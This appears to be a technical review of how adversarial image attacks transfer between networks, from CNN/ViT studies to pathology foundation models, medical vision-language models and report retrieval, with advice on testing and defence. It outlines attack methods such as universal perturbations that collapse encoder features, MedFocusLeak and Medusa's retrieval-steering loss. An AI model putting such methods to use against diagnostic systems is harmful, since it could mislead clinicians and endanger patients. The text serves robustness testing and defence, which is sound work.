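Each row shows how good a network is as a surrogate, and each column shows how fragile it is as a target. (One passage in the paper swaps rows and columns, but the caption and worked examples match this layout.) BiT-50 is the weakest surrogate and the most fragile target. Attacks made on it fooled the other groups 8% of the time, while attacks made on the other groups fooled it 33% of the time. ViT-L is the reverse, a good surrogate that is hard to fool. Its adversarial examples fooled BiT-50 on 42.5% of images, while BiT-50's fooled ViT-L on 5.7%.

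A rough model separates these properties. Let $t_{ij}$ be the success rate from surrogate $i$ to target $j$, and suppose that

$$t_{ij} = s_i + v_j + k_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the quality of $i$ as a surrogate, $v_j$ is the fragility of $j$ as a target, and $k_{ij}$ is the contribution of whatever the two share, which is the same in both directions. Then

$$t_{ij} - t_{ji} = (s_i - v_i) - (s_j - v_j)$$

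and $k_{ij}$ drops out. Real success rates don't add up this neatly, especially near 0% and 100%. But the model shows why a tester who has run only one direction can't tell a good surrogate from a fragile target.

Architecture may not be the only reason that transfer between the groups was low. The ViTs fooled the BiTs about three times as often as they fooled the ResNets, although BiTs and ResNets are both CNNs. Unlike the ResNets, the ViTs and BiTs had both been pre-trained on large datasets. When Mahmood and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, where the ResNets had also learned from ImageNet photographs, the gap disappeared. ViT-B fooled BiT-50 on 40.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 44.0%.

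Image size also mattered. On ImageNet, ViT-B's adversarial examples fooled a ViT-L that takes 224-pixel images 89.1% of the time, but one that takes 512-pixel images only 39.6% of the time, less often than they fooled ResNet-50. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* had already found that resizing an adversarial example can greatly weaken it, so that study cropped or padded the images instead. A surrogate whose input size differs from the target's can therefore make the target look safer than it is.

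### What later work changed for CNNs and ViTs

Other studies found the same asymmetry. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), attacks made on CNNs seldom fooled ViTs, while attacks made on ViTs transferred better to other networks. The suggested reason is that ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. If a CNN attack mostly alters this detail, it will have little effect on a ViT. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives a similar explanation for examples produced by query attacks, and also reports that transfer within a family weakened as the models grew larger.

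Researchers soon improved transfer by adapting the attack to ViTs. The method in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) ignores the gradient through a ViT's attention units and changes only some patches at each step. Both measures are meant to keep the attack from overfitting the surrogate. In tests on eight ViTs and seven CNNs, transfer improved greatly and occurred between very different architectures. The researchers concluded that the features of ViTs and CNNs differ less than one might suspect. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had reported strong transfer between ViTs for a group of attacks designed around tokens and attention.

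*Patch-Fool* (2022) also disputes the common belief that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, because it rests on existing attacks that don't exploit how a ViT relates its patches to one another. A low transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs under ordinary PGD may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the architectures.

### CNNs and ViTs trained on medical images

Most of the medical evidence on architecture comes from pairs of CNNs. Bortsova and colleagues, for example, used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 and found that attacks usually transferred less well when the surrogate and target had different architectures. Studies of ViTs are fewer and harder to interpret. Curl and colleagues did not test transfer between CNNs and ViTs, and their networks were not trained on medical data.

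In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on the same medical images. They trained the models to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen. On clean images, a ResNet-50 and a ViT had almost equal AUCs, 0.960 and 0.958. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.0015 reduced the ResNet's AUC to 0.429 and the ViT's to 0.827. In a second task, classifying stomach cancers, an attack with the same budget reduced the ResNet's AUC from 0.782 to zero.

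Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also included a BiT network, to check whether the ViT's advantage came from its size or its larger pre-training set. This table gives the share of 450 image tiles on which the attack changed the model's prediction.

| Attack and budget | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| Square, 0.0015 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
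| Square, 0.1 | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

BiT was about as vulnerable as the ResNet, so pre-training and size probably don't explain the ViT's resistance at the small budget. But none of these figures measures transfer, because the main results include no attack computed on one network and applied to another. The Square attack, which the study calls black-box, is a query attack. It places squares at random positions on the image and uses the target's responses to decide which to keep.

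The small budget also limits the comparison's practical relevance. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is less than four-tenths of one step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered slide in an ordinary file would round every change away. At a budget of 0.1, the three networks were almost equally easy to fool. This agrees with the white-box tests of Mahmood and colleagues, where PGD with a budget of 0.031 left no ViT more than 2% accurate on CIFAR-10. Fooling a ViT seems to take a larger change than fooling a CNN, but still a fairly small one.

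Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues traced the difference partly to the gradients. The ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's, and their patterns followed the patch borders, as expected from the equation for $\nabla_{x_p} L$. Small gradients make a target harder to fool with a tiny change, but they don't make a model a poor surrogate, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradients' signs.

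In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) set out to test transfer from a ViT to CNNs. They trained a ViT, a ResNet-50 and a VGG16 on the same photographs of five skin conditions. PGD lowered the ViT's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%, the ResNet's from 94.2% to 70.0% and the VGG's from 84.0% to 54.4%. If all the adversarial examples came from the ViT, as the stated aim implies, the ResNet and VGG lost 36% and 44% as much accuracy as the ViT did. But Sadik and colleagues take the figures as evidence that CNNs are more robust than ViTs, which makes sense only if they attacked each network directly. They also don't state the perturbation budget, so the figures can't establish how well the attack transfers or whether CNNs are more robust.

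In *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024) ran a clearer transfer test, though only between two CNNs. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 and an EfficientNet-B0 on the same chest X-rays, half of them from COVID-19 patients, and attacked the EfficientNet with adversarial images made on the ResNet. With FGSM at a budget of 0.05, the white-box attack reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 68.4%, and the transfer attack did more damage, reducing the EfficientNet's to 50.1%.

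Akhtom and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 is the more robust architecture, but the EfficientNet labelled every one of those X-rays COVID-19, as it might with any noise of that strength. Shuffled noise would test this, and running the attack from the EfficientNet to the ResNet would show how the ResNet fares as a target. The white-box results also need checking, because PGD at that budget left the ResNet 84.7% accurate and so did less damage than FGSM. Carlini and colleagues treat an iterative attack doing less damage than a single-step one as a warning that something is wrong with the attack.

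### Sixty deepfake detectors

The largest controlled test of architecture is the September 2026 study by Mamede and colleagues, which used deepfake detectors rather than medical models. Its 60 detectors gave 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs for each of two attacks. The six architectures were three CNNs (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detectors they were computed on, so failure of the attack itself could not explain low transfer.

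To isolate the effect of architecture, the researchers fixed the pre-training and training images of both detectors and compared pairs that shared an architecture with pairs that didn't. They averaged the difference over 90 such settings, and did the same for each of the other factors. The figures are percentage points added to the attack success rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Attack built to survive small image changes |
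|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Only the broad family, CNN or transformer | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |
| Pre-training dataset | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training images | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |

Choosing a surrogate from the same broad family as the target improved transfer little compared with choosing one with the same architecture. This is consistent with the 2018 ImageNet results, where a family meant versions of one design, such as ResNets of different depths. A ResNet-34 and an EfficientNet-B4 are both CNNs but have less in common than two ResNets do.

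Sharing the exact architecture matters most for transfer under AutoAttack, but under the other attack it matters less than sharing pre-training or training images. Mamede and colleagues hypothesize that networks with the same architecture respond alike to small local changes, that networks with a common history learn overlapping features even when their designs differ, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. The ranking of the main factors stayed the same when they left out any one architecture or training set.

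They found no clear asymmetry between transformers and CNNs. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to CNNs was 2.3 points lower than in the other direction, and under the other attack it was 0.9 points higher. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. The advantage of ViTs as surrogates in the 2021 experiments may therefore be partly due to the particular networks, attacks or training, so a tester can't assume that ViTs will be better surrogates.

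The low average success rates across surrogates greatly understated the danger. Counting all surrogates and both attacks, at least one altered version of the image fooled the target 96% of the time. Excluding surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had trained on all its manipulated images cut AutoAttack's rate of success with at least one surrogate from 92% to 30%, while the other attack's rate fell only from 90% to 63%. So even if one attack seems harmless without a surrogate that closely matches the target, a different attack may still succeed.

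These combined rates give the attacker many attempts at each image. Even with the exclusions, each target was tested on at least 60 altered versions of every image, made with at least 30 surrogates and two attacks. If each version worked independently on 5% of images, at least one would work on about 95% of them. The combined rate therefore rises with the number of surrogates in the test.

### Which surrogates to include

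A manufacturer should test its model with at least three surrogates: a separately trained copy of the target's own architecture, a close relative and a network from a distant family. For a product built on DenseNet-121, these could be another DenseNet-121, a DenseNet-169 and a ViT. All three should take images of the same size and train on the same data. They should also have comparable pre-training, because otherwise the effect of pre-training can't be separated from that of architecture. The ViT should be attacked both with PGD and with a method adapted to ViTs.

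Adding a hybrid makes sense when the attacker's choice is hard to predict. Mahmood and colleagues included a network that combines a ViT with a ResNet-50, and its adversarial examples fooled every other CIFAR-10 network at least 26.7% of the time, the highest minimum of any surrogate. SwinUNETR, the best surrogate in most of Malik and colleagues' segmentation tests, is also a hybrid.

Suppose attacks made on a surrogate with the target's architecture fool the target on 60 of 100 images, those made on a related architecture on 25, and those made on a distant one on 5. An attacker who picks one of the three surrogates at random could expect the mean success rate, 30%. The worst case is 60%, for an attacker who knows or guesses the target's architecture. An attacker who can submit all three versions of each image and use whichever works would succeed on 60% to 90% of images, depending on how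 much the successes overlap. The tester should report the worst case beside the mean, along with the number of surrogates tried.

Leaving out the surrogate that shares the target's architecture would lower the worst case to 25%. That figure applies only if the attacker can't discover the target's architecture, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* points out that transfer itself can reveal it. Many adversarial examples work only within one family of architectures, so an attacker who can see the target's answers could learn its family by checking which surrogate's examples fool it most often.

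## Attacks across large pre-trained medical models

Many developers of medical imaging tools now download a foundation model (a large model pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) instead of training their own network. They keep its weights fixed and train only a small classifier on the features it extracts. Others send the image to a general vision-language model, which answers written questions about it in text.

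An attacker who downloads the same public encoder (the network that extracts the features) that a product uses lacks only the classifier, so the attack is close to white-box, as with the frozen backbones described earlier. If the product uses a private encoder, or the attacker guesses the wrong one, the attack has to transfer from one encoder to another. Published studies often report both cases together, but a tester should separate them.

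### Why the missing classifier matters so little

An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing the features, without knowing how the classifier uses them. Let $z$ be the encoder's features for an image, scaled to length 1. Let $w$ be the difference between the classifier's weights for the correct class and its weights for some other class. Leaving out constant terms, the correct class leads by $w \cdot z$. If the attack turns the features by an angle $\varphi$, the new features are

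$$z' = \cos\varphi \; z + \sin\varphi \; u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $z$. The lead becomes

$$w \cdot z' = \cos\varphi \,(w \cdot z) + \sin\varphi \,(w \cdot u)$$

The attacker can calculate $\cos\varphi$ from the encoder alone. As an invented example, suppose the lead is 3 and the attack lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.2. The original lead shrinks to 0.6, and the classifier adds $0.98\,(w \cdot u)$, which could be positive or negative. If $w \cdot u$ is −1, the lead becomes −0.38 and the answer is wrong. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer appears, because that depends on $w$.

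### One pattern, seven pathology encoders

Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack used this idea on everyday images, with a separate perturbation for each one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on any slide of stained tissue. Their October 2025 preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, had the same main results.

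They made the pattern with UNI2-h, a public pathology encoder, and 900 small patches of colorectal tissue. The pattern starts blank. At each step, the attack adds it to a few patches, runs the clean and altered versions through UNI2-h, and adjusts the pattern to lower the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. The attack uses no labels or classifier. To limit overfitting, it uses only a random half of the pattern at each step and ignores the attention gradient, as in the 2021 ViT attack described earlier. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to other encoders.

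The whole process took about 13 minutes on one workstation. Using all 100,000 available patches was not significantly better than using 900, so an attacker needs few images.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on clean features from each of seven encoders, which took less than two seconds per classifier. They tested the classifiers on 7,180 patches from 50 other patients, adding the same pattern to every patch. The task was to sort the patches into nine tissue classes. These are the encoders for which the article gives exact figures before and after the attack:

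| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the pattern | Loss in points | Share of UNI2-h's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% | 85.1 | 100% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% | 71.7 | 84% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% | 47.7 | 56% |

Accuracy on a fourth encoder, Virchow, fell to 24.5%. The article shows the results for H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini only in charts, but reports a substantial drop for all of them.

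The UNI2-h row represents an attacker who has the target's encoder but not its classifier. Guessing among nine equally common classes would score 11%, so a product with accuracy this low would be useless. An attack that also used the classifier and computed a separate perturbation for each patch reduced accuracy to 0%. In this test, accuracy was at most 12 points higher when the attacker lacked the classifier and prepared the pattern in advance.

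The other rows measure transfer between encoders. Virchow2 lost 84% as much accuracy as UNI2-h, although the attacker did not have Virchow2's weights. The universal pattern was far stronger than FGSM, but it did not transfer a larger share of its effect. FGSM reduced accuracy to 67.2% on UNI2-h and 70.5% on Virchow2, so Virchow2 lost 89% as much as UNI2-h. Wang, Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their method was much better at making attacks transfer. FGSM is also a weak baseline, and the article does not state the perturbation budget used for it.

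Two further experiments are consistent with the earlier account of overfitting. In the first, as the researchers let the pattern move further during optimisation, damage to UNI2-h kept rising, while damage to the other encoders peaked and then fell. In the second, they made patterns using a group of encoders in turn. Patterns from larger groups transferred more evenly to encoders outside the group but did less damage to each encoder inside it.

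### The budget and the controls

The perturbation budget was 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 7.8% of the intensity range. That is almost eight times the share that Bortsova and colleagues judged subtle on retinal photographs and X-rays. Wang, Yang and colleagues call the changes visually imperceptible, but also report "clear visual perturbations" after adding the pattern to tumour images from another collection. They don't describe testing whether pathologists could spot the changes.

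As a control, they added uniform random noise between −20 and 20, which had a negligible effect on the encoders. This rules out the simplest explanation, that any change of this size would do the same damage. But the comparison slightly favours the attack, because many of the pattern's values sit at the limits of ±20. Uniform noise has a root-mean-square size of 11.5, while a pattern entirely at the limits would have a size of 20. Using the pattern's own pixels, shuffled, as the control would correct for this.

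The pattern contains dark specks that resemble scattered cell nuclei and a faint grid that matches the 14-pixel squares UNI2-h cuts each image into. The researchers conclude that the attack transfers because these encoders all process images in squares and rely on nuclei. A tester could separate the two explanations by shifting the pattern seven pixels sideways and down, which would keep the false nuclei but misalign the grid with the squares.

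They also found smooth muscle harder to attack than other tissue and attribute this to its uniform texture. Another possibility is that the encoders' classifiers labelled many altered patches "smooth muscle" regardless of the tissue shown, which would make real smooth muscle patches look resistant. The labels given to patches from each tissue class would show whether this happened.

### Other tissues and other kinds of network

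The pattern also worked on images unlike the colorectal patches used to make it. On tumour images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the article reports losses of 16.1 to 51.6 points across the encoders, while the preprint reports about 20% for every encoder. It is unclear why the figures differ, so the size of the effect on new tissue is uncertain, but both versions support the claim that the attacker doesn't need images of the same organ.

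Two of the targets were pathology CNNs, KimiaNet and CSCO. On a set of lung and colon images, KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.9%, and CSCO's from 83.1% to 20.0%. CNNs don't cut images into squares, so the grid can't be the only reason the pattern transfers. But the article reports the noise control for the foundation models and not for these CNNs, so some of their drop in accuracy could come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

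The pattern did much less damage to CONCH, an encoder that can match tissue images with text. The accuracy of a linear classifier on its features fell from 95.6% to 78.9%. When CONCH instead classified images by matching them to written class names, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

### The same encoder inside a larger system

SlideChat is a vision-language assistant that answers questions about whole pathology slides, using CONCH to encode the patches. Wang, Yang and colleagues used CONCH to make a new pattern and added it to every patch before SlideChat processed the slide. The attack and the target again share an encoder, although the attacker didn't use the language model.

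SlideChat's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on oestrogen receptor status, which helps determine treatment for breast cancer, and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone receptor status. Its accuracy across all the tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that combining many patches does not remove the damage. The receptor results support that conclusion, but an overall loss of five points is small for an attack on the system's own encoder.

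One reason may be that SlideChat had little accuracy to lose. If it answers some questions mainly from the wording, or from which diagnoses are most common, corrupting the image will hardly change those answers. Running it on blank patches would show how far its score falls without any information from the image. A manufacturer should therefore measure the damage to the final answer as well as to the encoder's features.

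### MedFocusLeak and general vision-language models

An attacker usually can't download the encoder inside a commercial vision-language model. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to vision-language models using a method called MedFocusLeak. Their surrogates were four versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The targets were two general open models (Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL), two medical models (MedVLM-R1 and BioMedLlama-Vision), and two closed commercial models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

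MedFocusLeak has a language model write a false but plausible version of the findings. It renders that text on a white image, then perturbs the medical scan so that the surrogate models extract similar features from both images. The perturbation stays in background areas, and an extra loss term draws attention away from the diseased region. The lesion attack of Li and colleagues instead perturbs the lesion itself. Both groups report beating their baselines, so it is unclear which region gives better transfer.

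The test used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghosh and colleagues report a score of 0.408 on GPT-5, compared with 0.225 for the best baseline.

The 0.408 for GPT-5 is the product of two numbers, so it does not mean that GPT-5 gave a wrong diagnosis for 41% of images. The first number, about 0.48, is GPT-4's average rating, from 0 to 1, of how much GPT-5's description of the altered image differs from its description of the clean one. The second, 0.85, is the similarity between the two images, as measured by a medical image encoder. The written definition uses the geometric mean of the two numbers, which would give 0.64, but the main results use their product.

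GPT-4 was instructed to give a score of 0.9 to 1 for a plausible change to a critical detail, 0.4 to 0.6 for an ambiguous or very minor change, and 0.2 to 0.3 for an unchanged diagnosis. An average of 0.48 could come from a mix of serious errors and failed attacks, or from ambiguous changes on nearly every image. An attack that does nothing might still score 0.2 or more. The score also compares the target model's answer with its own earlier answer, so an attack that corrects an error could count as a success. Models can also vary their wording when asked the same question twice. Having GPT-4 rate two answers about the same clean image would be a useful control, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report one.

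The baseline figure is also doubtful. The article's text gives 0.225, but its main table lists scores on GPT-5 of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33 for three of the baselines. The separate tables for each type of image agree with the higher figures:

| Images | Best baseline on GPT-5 | MedFocusLeak on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Skin | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mammography | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| MRI | 0.33 | 0.41 |
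| Ultrasound | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| CT | 0.32 | 0.40 |

MedFocusLeak still leads in every comparison, but by about a quarter on average, whereas the text claims that it nearly doubles the baseline. The ultrasound table also labels its GPT-5 column "predicted" without explaining the term, so those figures may not be measurements.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the altered images and the resulting answers from 1 to 5. MedFocusLeak scored 3.94 for clinically misleading text and 3.5 for image quality, where 3 meant noticeable changes in a still-readable image and 5 meant no visible difference. Its changes were harder to see than those of the two baselines the interns also rated, but probably still visible.

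Based on the interns' ratings, MedFocusLeak probably causes real diagnostic errors on some of the models, but we can't tell from the automatic score how often this happens on GPT-5. A simpler test would use questions with one correct answer and count only those that the model answered correctly before the attack.

### Medusa and the retrieval of medical reports

Some systems search a library of medical reports for ones that match the patient's image, then pass them to a vision-language model to help it write a new report. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks the search step by perturbing healthy chest X-rays to make the system retrieve reports of pneumonia.

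The search uses an image-text encoder that gives similar features to an X-ray and to a report that describes it. Medusa moves the features of the X-ray towards several false reports and away from the correct one. If $v$ is the feature vector of the altered image, $t^+$ that of the correct report and $t_k^-$ those of the false ones, the attack minimises

$$-\log \frac{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(v,\,t_k^-)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(v,\,t_k^-)/\tau} + e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(v,\,t^+)/\tau}}$$

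where sim is the cosine and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. For example, with one false report, $\tau$ = 0.07 and similarities of 0.30 to the correct report and 0.20 to the false one, the fraction is about 0.19. If the attack reverses the two similarities, it rises to about 0.81.

The surrogates were three medical image-text encoders (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and a general CLIP model. The table shows how often the final reports written by LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, indicated pneumonia. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is an older attack on several surrogates at once.

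| Target encoder | Image network | Medusa, 2/255 | Medusa, 8/255 | Medusa, 32/255 | Baseline, 2/255 | Baseline, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| BiomedCLIP | ViT-L/14 | 48% | 66% | 93% | 31% | 28% |
| MONET | ResNet-50 | 14% | 63% | 87% | 4% | 2% |

The test used 100 X-rays that the system had classified as normal, which excludes most errors that existed before the attack. A language model judged the reports and agreed with human annotators on 96.6% of a sample of 500. Shang and colleagues claim an average success rate above 90% with suitable settings. With LLaVA-Med, the average reaches 93% only at a perturbation budget of 32/255 (12.5% of the intensity range), and it is 76% at 8/255.

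The MONET and BiomedCLIP results are better evidence of transfer than the PMC-CLIP results, because attack success on those two models rises substantially from the smallest budget to the largest. PMC-CLIP is already vulnerable to every attack at the smallest budget, so it may respond the same way to any noise. The experiment had no random-noise control to test this. The comparison with the baseline is also uneven, because the baseline attack only pushes the image away from the correct report, while an attack counts as successful only if the model reports pneumonia.

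### Do Medusa's surrogates and targets really share nothing?

Shang and colleagues state that Medusa's surrogates share no architecture or training data with its targets, but their own descriptions contradict the claim about architecture. If the whole claim were true, Medusa would be strong evidence that transfer needs neither. The target PMC-CLIP uses a ViT-B/16 image network, as do three of the four surrogates (MGVLA, MedCLIP and the general CLIP model). PMC-CLIP was also the easiest target to fool. With only three targets, this could be a coincidence, and PMC-CLIP may be fragile for other reasons.

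The data claim is true of the datasets they list, since no surrogate shares one with a target. But they list only the datasets used for fine-tuning. For BiomedCLIP, that is Medifics, a collection of conversations about radiology and skin cancer images. According to the title of the paper that introduced BiomedCLIP, its developers pre-trained it on fifteen million scientific image-text pairs. The papers behind PMC-CLIP and MONET also describe models built from biomedical documents or medical literature. If the surrogates' earlier training included figures from some of the same journals, surrogate and target would share images that the list leaves out.

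The choice of surrogates is also unclear. One passage lists the separate set of four, but another describes a leave-one-out design in which one model is the target and the other two are surrogates. If the three retrieval encoders were rotated through these roles, the four listed models would not have been the surrogates used in the test, and overlap in the encoders' medical literature would matter even more.

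### What else the models might have in common

The pathology study has a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues write that the seven encoders learned from "different large-scale datasets", but these datasets could share slides, and the researchers did not check for overlap. The encoders are also not fully independent, because Paige released both Virchow models and Bioptimus released the two H-optimus models and H0-mini. None of the six targets comes from the group that developed UNI2-h, so a shared developer can't explain UNI2-h's results.

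These studies and the deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues are strong evidence that an attack doesn't need the target's exact architecture or a known shared dataset. They don't show that attacks still transfer between models with no training images in common, because developers of large models often draw on the same public slides, journals and websites, and few publish a complete list of their images.

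Similar training objectives are another possible cause. Most pathology encoders learn without labels, either by recognising altered versions of the same image or by predicting hidden parts of an image. This could lead separate encoders to learn the same features even from different slides. CONCH, which was trained with text, lost only 17 points to the UNI2-h pattern, while Prov-GigaPath lost 48 and Virchow2 lost 72. This fits the explanation, but CONCH may also differ in size, design and training images.

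MedFocusLeak suggests that similar training data may help attacks transfer. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the CLIP surrogate trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images, GPT-4's average rating for the attack on Gemini fell from almost 0.5 to 0.04. Removing any other surrogate left it between 0.15 and 0.31. Gemini's training images may resemble LAION's, but the removed model was also the largest of the four surrogates, which could also explain the drop.

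A controlled experiment could separate these causes with much smaller encoders. Researchers would split slides from many patients into two sets with no patients in common, then train an encoder on each set with each of two objectives, keeping the architecture fixed. If attacks transferred well between encoders trained with the same objective on different patients, shared images could not be the reason. Repeating the experiment with each set from a different hospital would also remove similarities in staining and scanning.

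### Models that developers have since replaced

Several of the targets are no longer current. The MedFocusLeak results cover GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. LLaVA-Med, which generated the reports in the Medusa table, dates from 2023. The pathology test included Virchow and H-optimus-0 as well as their successors, Virchow2 and H-optimus-1. Virchow2 was hardly safer than Virchow, with 25.5% accuracy under attack compared with 24.5%.

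Results for an old public encoder stay relevant for as long as products use it, because a frozen encoder doesn't change when its developer releases a new one. If a vendor hosts the model, an update can change the target without any action by the product's manufacturer. The manufacturer should therefore record the exact model version in each test and repeat the test after every update. For a product built on a public encoder, the manufacturer should test one attack made using that encoder and another made using a different encoder, and report the results separately.

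## Reducing a system's exposure

If attacks transfer to a product in testing, its manufacturer can change the model's design, its training, the processing of incoming images, and how those images reach the model. Bortsova and colleagues suggest first asking whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input without anyone noticing. If both answers are yes, the researchers advise taking precautions, especially when the output affects important clinical or financial decisions.

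### Making the target harder to copy

Bortsova and colleagues recommend relying less on popular architectures, pre-trained weights and public images, so that an attacker finds it harder to build a similar surrogate. They also advise against publishing the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public datasets used, or details of the patients and scanners. But they want manufacturers to disclose how they evaluated the system and on what data, because otherwise outsiders can't easily check that it is safe.

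In their experiments on retinal photographs, dropping pre-training made attacks from matching surrogates less damaging, though still strong enough to make the model useless. Dropping pre-training also lowered clean AUC, most of all when the target had few training images. On lymph node patches, with the full training set, it did not lower clean AUC but made those attacks stronger.

Developers have to measure the effect of each change on their own task. Bortsova and colleagues recommend unusual components only to complement explicit defences, and only if they don't significantly reduce performance or substantially slow development.

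Secrecy helps only if the attacker guesses wrong, and an attacker who knew nothing about the product would probably try ImageNet weights first because they are so common. An attacker can also train several surrogates, and the deepfake experiments suggest that this can work even without the target's architecture or full training set.

A test that assumes the attacker doesn't know the model does not measure the damage an attacker could do if the model's details leaked. A manufacturer can replace a stolen password in minutes, but replacing a leaked architecture means retraining the model and probably validating it again. The manufacturer should therefore report the white-box result as the worst case and treat secrecy as something that may make that case less likely.

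Transparency rules may also limit how much manufacturers can keep secret. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, notes that the European Union's AI Act introduces duties of transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These duties don't necessarily conflict with the advice above, since a manufacturer can give a regulator design details without publishing them.

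### Does announcing a defence help the attacker?

A manufacturer might also have to decide whether to reveal that its model is defended. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied this question in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine attacks and 181 models trained on everyday images. They took the defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

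The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the target's clean error rate. The defended surrogate is the one that ranked in the middle for white-box robustness.

| Images | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

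Attackers do best when their surrogate matches the target, so they would like to know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the defender chooses a type of target and the attacker chooses a type of surrogate. These are the target's error rates on ImageNet, including its clean errors, for an attack that uses momentum and variance tuning:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
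|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender can keep its choice secret, its best strategy is to pick at random. Let $q$ be the probability that it deploys an undefended model. The two surrogates are equally good for the attacker when

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

which gives $q$ = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. If the defender has to reveal its choice, it picks the defended model, the attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. Openness therefore costs 0.34 percentage points.

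Across nine attacks and two datasets, openness hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and that mixing several kinds of defence might help more than this simple game suggests.

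For a medical product, the added error from disclosing a defence looks small. In the ImageNet example, defending the model cut the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41% even though the attacker knew about the defence. The added error also depends on the game's rule that an open defender must commit to one type of model. If the defender could announce the probabilities and keep only the random draw secret, the error rate would again be 36.07% with either surrogate, so openness would add no error. In any case, few hospitals would accept a product that used an undefended model for a fifth of its patients. The game also covers only disclosure of whether a defence exists. Publishing the architecture or weights could help an attacker much more.

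### Adversarial training

The best-known way to defend a model is adversarial training, which trains it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Awad and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that altered image. Training alternates between the two, so each attack is computed against the current weights. Each update needs several extra gradient calculations, so training takes much longer. Awad and colleagues used a version that needs less computation because it calculates the gradients for the image and the weights in one pass.

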